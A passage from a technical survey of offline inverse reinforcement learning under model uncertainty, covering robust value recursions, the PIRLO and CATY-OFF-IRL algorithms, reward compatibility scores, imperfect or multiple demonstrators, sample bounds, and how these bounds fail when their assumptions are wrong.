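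| Best case | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

In the best case, all 0.2 moves from $z$ to $x$. In the worst case, only 0.1 can be taken from $x$, so the other 0.1 comes from $y$, which lowers the expected value less. The expected value can therefore rise by 0.20 but fall by only 0.16.

For the expert's own actions, one first has to strike off the next states that PIRLO rules out.

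When each next state has its own probability interval, the learner finds the best case by first giving every state its lower limit. It then adds the remaining probability to the most valuable state until that state reaches its upper limit, then to the second most valuable, and so on. For the worst case, it starts with the least valuable state and works up. If each share in the example may be off by 0.2, the intervals are 0 to 0.3 for $x$, 0.4 to 0.8 for $y$ and 0.1 to 0.5 for $z$. The lower limits add up to 0.5. The learner adds 0.3 of the remaining 0.5 to $x$ and 0.2 to $y$, which gives the same best case as before.

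The results match because the two sets are identical when there are three next states, but they differ when there are four. Suppose each of four next states has a probability of 0.25, two are worth 1 and two are worth 0. Intervals of ±0.2 allow an expected value of up to 0.9, since both states worth 1 can gain 0.2 at once, while the L1 ball with radius 0.4 allows at most 0.7.

KL sets need a short numerical search. For next states that occur in the log, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

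$$p'(s') = \mu\,\frac{\hat p(s')}{\nu - V(s')}$$

in the best case, so the probability of a next state grows as its value approaches a threshold $\nu$ above all of them. The requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 determines $\mu$, and a one-dimensional search finds the $\nu$ at which the KL limit is just met. (If the best next state never occurred in the log, it may still receive some probability.)

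Small margins at each triple can add up to a wide range for the whole return. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and every triple has an L1 radius of $b$. At step $h$, the values of the next states differ by at most $H-h$, and the inner step can spread the two versions apart by at most $b$ times that difference. Summing over all steps gives

$$V_1^+ - V_1^- \;\leq\; b\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

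With $H = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, this limit is 4.5, and no policy can earn more than 10. Even a radius of 0.1 requires about 2,000 tries of each triple if there are ten possible next states. The actual range is often narrower than the limit because values rarely differ as much as they could, but a long horizon still requires a lot of data.

### Fixed policies and best policies

So far the policy was fixed. To find how much the best policy could earn, one replaces the average over the policy's actions by a maximum:

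$$V_h^\pm(s) = \max_a Q_h^\pm(s,a).$$

The upper recursion now maximises over both actions and models. It gives the return of the best policy in the most favourable environment, which is useful for deciding what to explore. The lower recursion maximises over actions and minimises over models, as in a game where the agent picks the actions and an imaginary opponent picks the next-state distributions. Grand-Clément uses this connection with two-player games throughout. When the policy is fixed, only the opponent makes choices, so finding the worst case means solving an ordinary decision process whose goal is to minimise the reward.

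There are two ways to read the lower value when the policy is free. It could be the best return a policy can guarantee without knowing the model, or the lowest return that an agent who does know the model might have to settle for. Under (s,a)-rectangularity these are equal:

$$\max_\pi \min_{p'} J(\pi; p') = \min_{p'} \max_\pi J(\pi; p').$$

To see why, let $\pi^-$ be the policy that takes the action with the highest $Q^-$ in every state, and let $p^-$ be the model that combines the minimising distributions. The policy $\pi^-$ earns at least the lower value in every allowed model, by the same induction as before. Under $p^-$, no policy earns more than the lower value, because the lower recursion is the Bellman equation for the best policy for that model.

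The equality can fail when the set links the actions. In Grand-Clément's example, exactly one of two actions works. An agent who knows which one works always gets the good outcome, instead of getting it half the time.

Noncompatibility compares the expert with the best policy, so CATY-OFF-IRL, the algorithm Lazzati and colleagues proposed in 2025 for scoring rewards offline, runs both recursions with a maximum over actions. For the candidate with $c = 0.3$, the highest optimal return is 0.124. The lowest is 0, because the agent can always decline the detour.

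The 2024 algorithms, IRLO and PIRLO, fix the expert's action in states that the expert visits and take the maximum over actions everywhere else. They need the maximum because the start-based definition compares the expert with the best possible behaviour off the expert's path.

PIRLO then accepts a reward as certain to fit if $Q^-$ of the expert's action is at least as high as $Q^+$ of every other action, in every state the expert visits. It keeps a reward as possible if $Q^+$ of the expert's action is at least as high as $Q^-$ of every other action. These comparisons are safe, but they can be too cautious because the two sides may come from different models.

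Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ both lead to the same state $m$, from which the expert then reaches a prize worth 1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. If $a_2$ carries an extra penalty of 0.1, then $a_1$ is better by 0.1 in every model. But the lowest value of $a_1$ is 0.2 and the highest value of $a_2$ is 0.7, so PIRLO leaves the reward undecided.

An exact test would have to use the same model on both sides. Lazzati and colleagues show that this leads to a bilinear program, an optimisation problem in which unknown quantities, here transition probabilities and state values, are multiplied together. Such problems are hard in general, so PIRLO uses the cautious comparison instead. This may leave some rewards off the list of those that certainly fit and add extra ones to the list of those that possibly fit. But every reward on the first list does fit, and the second list omits none that fit, as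 long as the consistent set contains the true model and the demonstrations show every state the expert reaches. When only untried actions are uncertain, the expert's return is the same in every model, so the difficulty disappears.

### The extremes depend on the reward

The worst-case environment must be computed separately for each candidate reward, because the inner step sorts the next states by value, and those values depend on the reward.

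Suppose nobody has tried $a_2$. If a candidate reward assigns 1 to $s_2$ and 0 to $s_1$, the worst model for the detour has $q = 0$. If another candidate instead assigns −1 to $s_2$, perhaps because the state is a hazard, the worst model has $q = 1$. Reusing $q = 0$ for the second candidate would give the detour a value of $-c$, when it could be as low as $-c-1$.

The best-case and worst-case models also depend on the policy. Suppose one action in $s_1$ gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, while $s_2$ always gives 0.5. The worst next state is $s_2$ for a policy that picks the better action in $s_1$, and $s_1$ for a policy that picks the worse one. Even with a single reward and policy, the upper and lower recursions may rank the next states differently. A state whose value could be between 0.2 and 0.9 ranks above a state with a certain value of 0.5 in the upper recursion and below it in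 the lower one.

So the learner can reuse the consistent set for every candidate reward, but it must rerun both recursions for each one to find the best-case and worst-case models.

### Running times and origins

Each run takes little computation. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, ordinary planning in a known environment takes on the order of $HS^2A$ operations, because it averages over the next states for every triple. Lazzati and colleagues give the same order for IRLO and CATY-OFF-IRL, which leave only the untried triples free. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, each recursion needs about 200 million multiplications, which takes seconds on a laptop.

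The reported running time for PIRLO's L1 balls is $O(HS^2A\log S)$, where the $\log S$ factor comes from sorting the next states for every step, state and action. Their order depends only on their values, so sorting once per step and direction is enough for all states and actions, which reduces the running time to $O(HS^2A)$.

Several groups developed these recursions for different purposes. Satia and Lave studied decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. In 2000, Givan, Leach and Dean introduced bounded-parameter Markov decision processes, in which each transition probability and reward has a lower and an upper limit. They computed intervals for the values by assigning probability to the next states in order of value. In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed robust dynamic programming, which plans for the worst model and covers many other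 sets, including KL sets. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner used the optimistic version for exploration in 2008 and called it extended value iteration, because it treats the choice of model as part of the agent's action. Lazzati and colleagues use that name for both the optimistic and pessimistic versions.

Much of this work concerns problems with a discount factor $\gamma$ and no last step from which to work backward. Robust value iteration therefore starts with any guess of the values and applies the lower recursion repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, since taking averages, maxima and minima never enlarges the largest difference between two sets of values. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 66 passes reduce the largest error to less than a thousandth of its initial size.

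### When the actions in a state share a budget

The methods above let every action go as badly as the data allow, all at the same time. An s-rectangular set can rule this out by linking the actions within a state. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study sets in which all actions in a state share one budget $\kappa$ for deviating from the estimated probabilities:

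$$\sum_a d_a\big(p_{sa}, \hat p_{sa}\big) \leq \kappa,$$

where $d_a$ measures the deviation, for example by the L1 distance or a KL divergence.

Suppose that a state has two actions, which we estimate lead to a good outcome (worth 1) with probability 0.8 and 0.6, and to a bad one (worth 0) otherwise. The L1 budget is 0.6, enough to lower these probabilities by 0.3 in total. If the agent always picks the first action, the opponent uses the whole budget on it, and the agent's expected value is 0.5. If the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, any reduction affects it only half the time, so its expected value is $0.7 - 0.15 = 0.55$. The best policy for such a set may therefore have to randomise, and comparing Q-values is no longer enough to find it.

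Ho and colleagues guess a value $\beta$ and compute how much of the budget the opponent needs to lower every action's expected value to $\beta$ or less. They solve this separately for each action by finding the smallest deviation that lowers its expected value that far. If these deviations add up to no more than the budget, the true worst-case value is at most $\beta$, and otherwise it is higher.

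In the example, reaching 0.6 uses $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ of the opponent's budget of 0.6. Reaching 0.5 would require $2 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.8$, which exceeds the budget. Halving the range gives 0.55, which uses exactly 0.6 and matches what the coin toss guarantees.

For weighted L1 distances, one pass over all states takes on the order of $AS^2\log S$ operations, compared with $AS^3\log S$ for the best earlier method. KL sets require $AS^2\log A$ and weighted Euclidean distances $AS^3$. These figures omit a factor that grows slowly with the desired precision. An ordinary planning pass takes $AS^2$, while general-purpose interior-point solvers need about $A^3S^3$ in practice. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the general solver needs $10^{12}$ operations and the L1 method about $10^8$, ignoring constants. In experiments on synthetic and standard benchmark problems, Ho and colleagues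 found their algorithms several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers.

One can find the best case without this method by computing each action's best-case value with the full budget and taking the highest. This works because an agent who hopes for the most favourable model will choose a single action, so the whole budget can go to that action.

Exact step-by-step recursions are unlikely to extend far beyond (s,a)- and s-rectangular sets. According to Ho and colleagues, Grand-Clément and co-authors showed in 2024 that these are essentially the only sets for which such recursions work for all rewards.

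## Scoring how badly a reward fits the demonstrations

A yes-or-no test of whether a reward explains an expert's choices doesn't distinguish a reward that almost fits from one that fits badly. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) illustrates this with an expert who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a soup at −1, and picks the muffin. A candidate reward that gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1 fails the test, because the expert should then have picked the cake. A candidate that gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1 also fails, although it rates the muffin 1 below the cake instead of 0.01 below.

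The test can also depend on very rare behaviour. Suppose an agent starts in one of 1,000 equally likely states and acts once, and the reward is $\theta$ for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$ in every state. Every $\theta \geq 0$ fits if the expert always plays $a_1$, but only $\theta = 0$ fits if the expert switches to $a_2$ in a single state, so the learner has to check all 1,000 states. Yet with $\theta = 1$, that one deviation lowers the expert's average reward by only 0.001. Lazzati and colleagues use this construction to prove that learning the feasible set can take at least as many observations of the expert as there are states.

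Their alternative, reward compatibility, keeps the size of the miss. The noncompatibility of a reward $r$ in a model $p'$ is

$$C(r;p') = J^*(r;p') - J^E(r;p'),$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J^E$ the expert's. When the learner knows only a consistent set $\mathcal{P}$, the reward has a best and a worst score:

$$C^b(r) = \min_{p' \in \mathcal{P}} C(r;p'), \qquad C^w(r) = \max_{p' \in \mathcal{P}} C(r;p').$$

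The true score lies between them if the set contains the true model. A worst score of zero therefore implies a true score of zero, which in turn implies a best score of zero:

$$\{r : C^w(r) = 0\} \subseteq \{r : C(r;p) = 0\} \subseteq \{r : C^b(r) = 0\}.$$

These are the sub-feasible, feasible and super-feasible sets of Lazzati and colleagues. The January 2025 version of the reward compatibility paper reverses the inclusions, placing the set of rewards with a best score of zero innermost. This is a slip, since the paper later identifies the sub-feasible set as the rewards with a worst score of zero.

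### The algorithm

CATY-OFF-IRL takes one candidate reward, the two datasets and a threshold, and works as follows.

1. Add up the candidate's rewards along each demonstration and average the totals. This estimates the expert's return.
2. List the triples in the behavioural log and estimate their transition probabilities by the observed shares.
3. Run the upper and the lower recursion, with a maximum over actions in both and only the unvisited triples left free.
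4. Read off the highest and lowest optimal returns at the starting state, and subtract the expert's average return from each. The results are the worst and the best score.
5. Compare both scores with the threshold and return two verdicts.

The score depends on the demonstrations only through their average return, so a state that appears in one trajectory in a thousand can shift that average by at most a thousandth of the range of possible returns. PIRLO, by contrast, needs demonstrations of every state the expert reaches.

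In the running example, the log with 50 successes in 200 tries of $a_2$ puts $q$ between 0.154 and 0.346. With $c = 0.25$, the detour is worth between −0.096 and 0.096. The highest optimal return is 0.096, and the lowest is 0 because the agent can stay with $a_1$. The best score is 0 and the worst is 0.096.

CATY-OFF-IRL as published would not give this answer, because it treats the observed share of 0.25 as exact. The detour is then worth exactly 0, and both scores are 0. With a threshold of 0, the algorithm would accept the candidate in every model, although the expert loses 0.05 if $q$ is really 0.3. Lazzati and colleagues prove that with enough data both scores come within $\epsilon$ of the values an infinite log would give. This guarantee doesn't ensure that the true score lies between the two estimates. To ensure that, the learner has to run the recursions on a set with margins, as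 above, and add a margin for the expert's average return.

### Moving the threshold

Let $\Delta$ be the largest loss the learner is willing to overlook. A reward whose worst score is at most $\Delta$ is acceptable in every model, and one whose best score exceeds $\Delta$ is unacceptable in every model. Anything else remains undecided. With $q$ between 0.154 and 0.346, the thresholds sort the candidates like this:

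| $\Delta$ | Rejected | Undecided | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $c < 0.154$ | 0.154 to 0.346 | $c \geq 0.346$ |
| 0.05 | $c < 0.104$ | 0.104 to 0.296 | $c \geq 0.296$ |
| 0.1 | $c < 0.054$ | 0.054 to 0.246 | $c \geq 0.246$ |

The candidate with $c = 0.25$ is undecided until $\Delta$ reaches 0.096. The undecided band is 0.192 wide in every row. Raising the threshold shifts the band, but only more tries of $a_2$ can narrow it.

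Estimation error adds a second choice, because the cut-off that the algorithm applies to the estimated scores need not equal $\Delta$. Suppose that each estimated score is within $\epsilon = 0.02$ of its target and $\Delta = 0.1$. A cut-off of 0.08 accepts no reward whose target score exceeds 0.1, but it may reject some with target scores between 0.06 and 0.1. A cut-off of 0.12 accepts every reward whose target score is at most 0.1, but it may also accept some with target scores up to 0.14. It makes sense to use the low cut-off on the worst score, where a pass certifies the reward, and the high one on the best score, where a failure discards it.

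At $\Delta = 0$ the cautious cut-off would be $-0.02$, and even a perfect fit would almost never pass it. Estimated scores therefore need some tolerance.

A positive threshold also relaxes what Lazzati and colleagues call the "bitter lesson", the ban on giving an untried action more immediate reward than the expert's. Suppose that, in a state the expert reaches with probability $d$, an untried action's immediate reward is $b$ higher than that of the expert's action. In the worst model, the untried action also leads to the most valuable next state, so an agent who takes it there gains at least $b$. The worst score is then at least $d \cdot b$. A threshold of 0.1 therefore admits explanations in which the expert gives up an immediate gain for something later, but that gain can be at most 0.1 in a state the expert always visits.

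Any such score depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 0.1 also multiplies the score by 0.1, so the candidate with $c = 0.25$ would pass a threshold of 0.01 without explaining the expert any better. For non-negative rewards, Lazzati and colleagues consider the ratio $J^E/J^*$ as an alternative. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change this ratio, but adding a constant does. Adding 1 to the reward of every action at the first step would make the worst ratio for this candidate $1/1.096 \approx 0.91$, and adding 10 would make it about 0.99. Lazzati and colleagues keep the difference, which is easier to analyse and matches how most of the field measures suboptimality. Whoever sets a threshold therefore has to fix the range of the rewards first.

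A badly wrong reward can also have a low score. A candidate that gives the muffin 0.99, the soup 1 and the cake 0 has a score of 0.01, the same as the candidate that slightly prefers the cake. An agent trained on the first candidate would eat the soup, which the expert hates. Nothing in the demonstrations distinguishes the two candidates.

### Experts who are known to be imperfect

So far, a perfect score meant that the expert was optimal. Suppose instead that the learner knows that the expert's return falls short of the optimum by some amount between $L$ and $U$, whatever the cause (a mistaken belief about the environment, for example). The score then measures how far the gap under a candidate reward lies from this range:

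$$\min_{x \in [L,U]} |g - x| = \max\{L - g,\; g - U,\; 0\}, \qquad g = J^*(r;p') - J^E(r;p').$$

As the model varies, $g$ runs from a lowest value $g^-$ to a highest value $g^+$. The largest distance from the range must occur at one of these two ends, so

$$C^w = \max\{L - g^-,\; g^+ - U,\; 0\}.$$

For the best score, one asks how close any model can bring the gap to the range. If all gaps lie below $L$, the closest is $g^+$, and if all lie above $U$, it is $g^-$. Otherwise some model hits the range exactly. This gives

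$$C^b = \max\{L - g^+,\; g^- - U,\; 0\}.$$

The step "some model hits the range exactly" requires the gap to vary continuously across the set of models. It does for sets built from counts, because blending any two allowed models gives another allowed model. The step can fail for an ensemble of separate models. If the ensemble has only two models, with gaps of 0 and 0.5, the formula returns a best score of 0 for the range 0.2 to 0.3, although both models miss the range by 0.2.

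Suppose the expert in the running example is known to lose between 0.02 and 0.05. The candidate with $c = 0.25$ has gaps from 0 to 0.096, so its best score is 0 and its worst is 0.046. With $c = 0.4$, the expert is optimal in every model, so both scores are 0.02, the least the expert is known to lose. Any $L$ above zero also penalizes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every expert optimal and so passes every test designed for an optimal expert.

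Estimating these scores takes no more data than before. An error in $g^-$ or $g^+$ changes each score by at most the size of that error, and the sample sizes don't depend on $L$ or $U$.

### How much data the scores need

For one candidate with rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that

$$\tau^E \geq \frac{2H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

demonstrations estimate the expert's return to within $\epsilon/2$ with probability at least $1 - \delta/2$. With $H = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this is about 3,500.

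A consistent set that contains the true model is valid for all rewards at once, but the expert's average return is estimated separately for each reward, so here the learner must correct for multiple tests. With a list of 1,000 candidates, $\ln(4/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(4000/\delta)$, and the number of demonstrations needed rises to about 9,000. To cover every possible reward, Lazzati and colleagues use the fact that the error is linear in the reward, so it is largest when each triple's reward is at one end of its range. This leaves $2^{SAH}$ rewards to check. With 10 states and 4 actions, the same calculation gives about 225,000 demonstrations.

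The behavioural log has to be larger still. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Lazzati and colleagues show that the following numbers of trajectories are enough:

$$\frac{H^5}{\epsilon^2 d_{\min}} \;\text{ for one reward}, \qquad \frac{H^4 S}{\epsilon^2 d_{\min}} \;\text{ for all rewards}.$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability with which the behavioural policy visits any triple. Both cases require about $\log(1/\delta)/\log(1/(1-d_{\min}))$ more trajectories to make sure that every covered triple appears at least once. The factor $S$ arises because the estimates must be accurate under every possible set of next-state values. For a single reward, the algorithm avoids this factor by splitting the log into $H$ parts, one per step, so that the probabilities it estimates at one step are independent of the values it has computed for later steps. The split introduces an extra factor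 of $H$, so it helps only when there are more states than steps.

Neither bound is useful when the states are too many to count. In the online setting, Lazzati and colleagues get around this with linear MDPs, where known features $\phi(s,a)$ with $d$ components determine the transition probabilities through

$$p_h(s'|s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(s') \rangle$$

for some unknown $\mu_h$, and rewards are linear in the same features. Their online algorithm, CATY-IRL, then needs on the order of $H^3 d/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations and $H^5 d^2/\epsilon^2$ exploratory trajectories, however many states there are. So the score escapes the lower bound that makes the feasible set unlearnable in the 1,000-state example, with its single deviation.

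The offline scores do not carry over to linear MDPs, because they are defined using a list of visited triples. In a large state space, most triples never occur in the log, and $d_{\min}$ can be tiny. The definition also allows any transition from an unvisited triple, even when the features determine the transition probabilities. For example, if an untried action's features are the average of those of two tried actions, its transition probabilities must be the average of theirs, but the consistent set still contains models in which it leads to the best state with certainty. A definition for linear MDPs would have to account for which feature directions the log covers, and Lazzati and colleagues leave this to future work.

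### What a fixed expert return presumes

CATY-OFF-IRL lets the optimal return vary with the model but subtracts the same expert return each time. This gives the exact best and worst scores if the behavioural log covers every triple that the expert visits, because the expert's return is then the same in every model.

Suppose the demonstrations show the expert playing $a_1$, which reaches a prize of 1 half of the time, but the behavioural log contains only $a_2$, which earns 0.3 for certain. An algorithm that estimates transitions from the behavioural log alone must allow for any probability $w$ from 0 to 1 that $a_1$ succeeds. The optimal return is then $\max(w, 0.3)$, which ranges from 0.3 to 1. Subtracting the expert's observed return of 0.5 gives scores from −0.2 to 0.5, but negative scores are impossible because no policy can beat the optimum. If the expert's return also varied with $w$,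 the score would be $\max(0, 0.3 - w)$, which ranges from 0 to 0.3. The true score is 0, because $a_1$ earns 0.5 on average and is therefore optimal.

Lazzati and colleagues use both versions. Their derivation for imperfect experts computes the expert's return under the varying model, while their proof of accuracy fixes it at its true value. The proof does not require the behavioural log to cover the expert's triples, which they consider an advantage over the feasible set. The fixed-return version indeed does not need this coverage. Its range still contains the true score, because the true model is in the set and the true expert return is subtracted, but the range can be much wider than necessary.

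The remedy is to estimate transitions from both datasets together. The paper mentions this as a practical option and avoids it only to keep the analysis simple. In this example, the demonstrations then determine $w$, and both scores become 0. On a finite log, some of the problem remains, because the transition probabilities for the expert's own actions have margins around them and the expert's return again differs between models.

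### Slack in a linear program

Another way to tolerate an imperfect fit is to relax the conditions for optimality directly. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, do this for problems with a discount factor $\gamma$ and no last step. Suppose that numbers $v(s)$ satisfy

$$v(s) \geq r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

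for every state and action. Then no policy can earn more than $v(s)$ from state $s$. If the average of $v$ over the starting states exceeds the expert's return by at most some slack, the expert is within that slack of optimal. Both conditions are linear in $r$ and $v$ together, so the rewards that pass form a convex set that standard solvers can search. Human judgements that one trajectory is better than another can enter as further linear constraints.

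The learner has only expert trajectories, so Kim and colleagues weight each inequality by how often the expert visits the state-action pair and add further slack for sampling error. With returns scaled to lie between −1 and 1, they prove that the expert is within

$$\epsilon_g + (1+B)\gamma^K + O\!\left(B\sqrt{\frac{SA}{N}}\right)$$

of every policy in a comparison class, up to logarithmic factors. Here $\epsilon_g$ is the chosen slack, $N$ the number of trajectories and $K$ their length. The class limits how often a policy may visit a pair to $B$ times the expert's frequency. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $B = 10$, the middle term is 1.41 for recordings of 40 steps, which says very little about returns that can differ by at most 2. At 100 steps it falls to 0.065.

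The slack $\epsilon_g$ plays a similar role to $\Delta$. Increasing it admits more rewards under which the expert performs less well. The set is never empty, even at zero slack, because the all-zero reward always passes. But Kim and colleagues warn that a slack close to zero tends to leave only trivial rewards like this one.

This method and CATY-OFF-IRL differ in how they treat untried actions. If the expert leaves actions untried, the comparison class cannot include every policy, however large $B$ is, because the weighting multiplies the inequalities for those actions by zero. Kim and colleagues state that a large enough $B$ does include every policy. Suppose that every pair the expert visits has reward −1 and every other pair has reward 0, which is the value the method assigns to unvisited pairs. An agent that permanently leaves the expert's path in the first step gets a return of 0, while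 the expert gets −1. The program still accepts this reward, since the only remaining inequalities are for actions the expert took. The slack covers sampling error and small mistakes by the expert, but the guarantee can be relied on only for policies that stay on pairs the expert visits. CATY-OFF-IRL would give the same reward a high worst-case score, because the untried action avoids the losses in some model.

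### Several demonstrators, none of them optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* builds on the same linear program. Each demonstrator $k$ has a declared bound $\epsilon^k$ on how far their return falls short of the optimum, and a reward stays in the set only if it satisfies all the bounds. For a single demonstrator, this is the same as accepting rewards with a noncompatibility of at most $\epsilon^k$. To give the bounds a fixed meaning, the method requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

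An additional demonstrator can only shrink the set, and does so exactly when their loss under some remaining reward exceeds their declared bound. This can happen when they visit pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs in total. They are all optimal under a reward of 0.01 on each of those pairs and zero elsewhere. A new demonstrator who spends 20% of the time on other pairs loses 0.002 under this reward, so a declared bound below 0.002 eliminates it.

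The set of inferred rewards can narrow toward the right ones even if every demonstrator is far from optimal. Suppose an agent starts in $x$ or $y$ with equal probability and makes one choice, and that the good action in each state is worth 0.5 and the bad one nothing. One demonstrator chooses well in $x$ and badly in $y$, and so loses 0.25. If the declared bound is also 0.25, the mistake in $y$ already accounts for all the loss the bound allows. A reward that moves the 0.5 in $x$ to the bad action would raise the loss to 0.5, so the bound excludes it. A second demonstrator who chooses well only in $y$ excludes rewards that make the same swap in $y$. This depends on the declared bounds being close to the actual losses, because a bound of 0.5 would keep the wrong reward and a bound of 0.2 would exclude the true one.

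The experiments compare this approach with maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that demonstrators choose better behaviour more often and so tends to reward whatever is frequent in the data. In a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. The experiments measured how much the truly optimal policy loses under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy. When later demonstrators instead knew more portals, and the last knew all 20, the loss with 20 demonstrators was 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with maximum entropy.

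A second experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to score chains of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The learned score ranked the correct chain above one with at most one error in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and in 75% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, worse than the 50% a constant score would get, because the wrong call was more common than the right one for most tools. The experiment favoured the new method because the demonstrators' skills were complementary by design. When the bounds are unknown, the paper suggests starting with generous ones and tightening them while watching validation performance, but this gives up the guarantee.

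The theory behind these results assumes the environment is known, and the version for large problems checks the inequalities only on pairs in the data. Best-case and worst-case scores could account for an unknown environment and for pairs outside the data. If the log covers everything the demonstrators do, their returns are the same in every model, so the model with the highest optimal return is the worst case for all of them. One run of the upper recursion is then enough to check whether a reward respects every declared bound in all models, and one run of the lower recursion is enough to check whether it does so in at least one.

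## When the assumptions behind the bounds fail

The bounds depend on the assumptions that the consistent set contains the real environment, that the expert planned for that environment, and that the expert's choices follow from the reward in the way the method supposes. These assumptions cannot be checked from the calculations. If any of them is false, the recursions still produce bounds, but those bounds can be wrong.

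### A set that misses the real environment

In the log where $a_2$ led to $s_2$ in 50 of 200 tries, Hoeffding's inequality puts $q$ between 0.154 and 0.346, so the learner accepts the candidate with $c = 0.35$ as certain to fit. But if $q$ is really 0.5, the detour earns 0.15 on average, which the expert gives up by always playing $a_1$, even though the learner reported a worst-case loss of zero.

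Bad luck is a poor explanation for such a log. If the tries were independent and $q$ was 0.5 throughout, 50 or fewer successes would turn up less than once in a billion logs. But there are more ordinary ways to get there:

- The state leaves out something relevant. Suppose $a_2$ works half of the time in dry weather and never in wet weather, and half of the tries took place in the wet. If the log doesn't record the weather, it shows a success rate of about 0.25, while an expert who works only on dry days faces 0.5.
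- The environment drifts while the log is being recorded. If $q$ rises steadily from 0 to 0.5, it averages 0.25, but an expert who gives demonstrations at the end faces 0.5.
- The interval is too narrow because the tries are not independent. Suppose they took place on eight days, 25 per day, and on any given day $a_2$ either always works or never does, with equal probability. The log then contains eight independent observations instead of 200. Two good days or fewer happen in 14% of such logs, and Hoeffding's inequality with $n = 8$ gives an interval from 0 to 0.73.

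A wider set fixes all three failures. Once the interval reaches 0.5, the candidate with $c = 0.35$ is undecided again, as it should be when $q$ is unknown.

Widening the interval helps much less if the expert reacts to something missing from the log. Suppose half of all days are dry, the true reward has $c = 0.4$, and the expert takes the detour only on dry days, when it is worth 0.1. Without the weather data, the expert seems to pick each action half of the time in the same state, which is optimal only if both actions are equally good, so $c = q$. Since the learner's interval for $q$ runs from 0.154 to 0.346, it rejects the true reward. An interval that includes 0.4 would readmit the true reward, but only through a model that is wrong on both dry and wet days, and no wider interval could certify it.

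This failure can be detected by comparing two returns. The expert earns 0.05 on average under the true reward, but the highest optimal return in the learner's set is 0. No policy can beat the optimum, so if the excess is larger than sampling error, either the set doesn't include the real environment or the expert knows something that isn't in the log. CATY-OFF-IRL already computes both numbers, so the check needs no further estimates.

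In settings like healthcare, missing observations can make near-optimal decisions look like mistakes. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation for the apparent mistakes.

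### Checks on held-out transitions

The learner can also build the set from one part of the log and test it on the rest. Suppose that 100 further tries of $a_2$ give 50 successes. Their 95% interval, 0.364 to 0.636, doesn't overlap with the earlier one. If $q$ had been the same throughout and the tries independent, then with probability at least 90% both intervals would contain $q$ and therefore overlap.

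Splitting the log by date reveals steady drift, which a random split would hide by putting early and late tries into both parts, so that both show a success rate of about 0.25. Comparing days or sites reveals conditions that many tries share. In the eight-day example, this is obvious because all the tries on a given day agree. To look for missing state variables, one can test whether the next state still depends on earlier events once the current state and action are fixed.

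With many triples, some checks fail by chance, so it is better to use a margin like PIRLO's that covers them all at once.

When there are too many states to count, the usual check is the probability the model assigns to held-out transitions. The average log loss is the sum of the environment's entropy and the KL divergence between the real and estimated distributions, so it can rank two models but doesn't show how far the better one is from the real distribution.

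Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound what the remaining error can cost. Let $\epsilon_P$ be the average KL divergence on the expert's state-action pairs, and let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the learned policy's average log loss on the expert's actions. In the real environment, the returns of the expert and of the learned policy then differ by at most

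$$\frac{\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,(C+1)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon_P}.$$

Here $C$ is an upper limit on the ratio of the two policies' visit frequencies for any pair, and $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $C = 2$ and $R_{\max} = 2$, the second term falls below 1 only if $\epsilon_P$ is below about 0.0000017. Hardly any test could confirm an error that small, so the bound is more useful as a warning about long horizons than as a threshold.

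No held-out check covers an action that nobody tried, or a change that happens after the log ends.

### An expert with mistaken beliefs

Now suppose the learner knows that $q = 0.5$. The true reward has $c = 0.3$, so the detour would earn 0.2 on average. But the expert believes the detour works only one time in ten, and never takes it. A learner who assumes the expert knows the environment concludes that $c$ is at least 0.5 and rejects the true reward. More data on the environment only makes the learner more confident in this mistake.

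Widening the set of environment models to include the one the expert believes in puts the true reward back in the super-feasible set, because the expert is optimal in that model. The true reward still cannot be in the sub-feasible set, because the expert is not optimal in the real environment. Transition data also put no limit on what a person might believe, so a set wide enough to be sure of including the expert's model may rule out very few rewards.

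The alternative is to infer the beliefs. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treat the reward, the real transition probabilities and the expert's beliefs about them as three separate unknowns. Each recorded step contributes

$$\pi(a_t|s_t;\,\text{reward, beliefs}) \cdot p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

to the likelihood, and their method, SERD, adjusts all the parameters to make the whole record as likely as possible.

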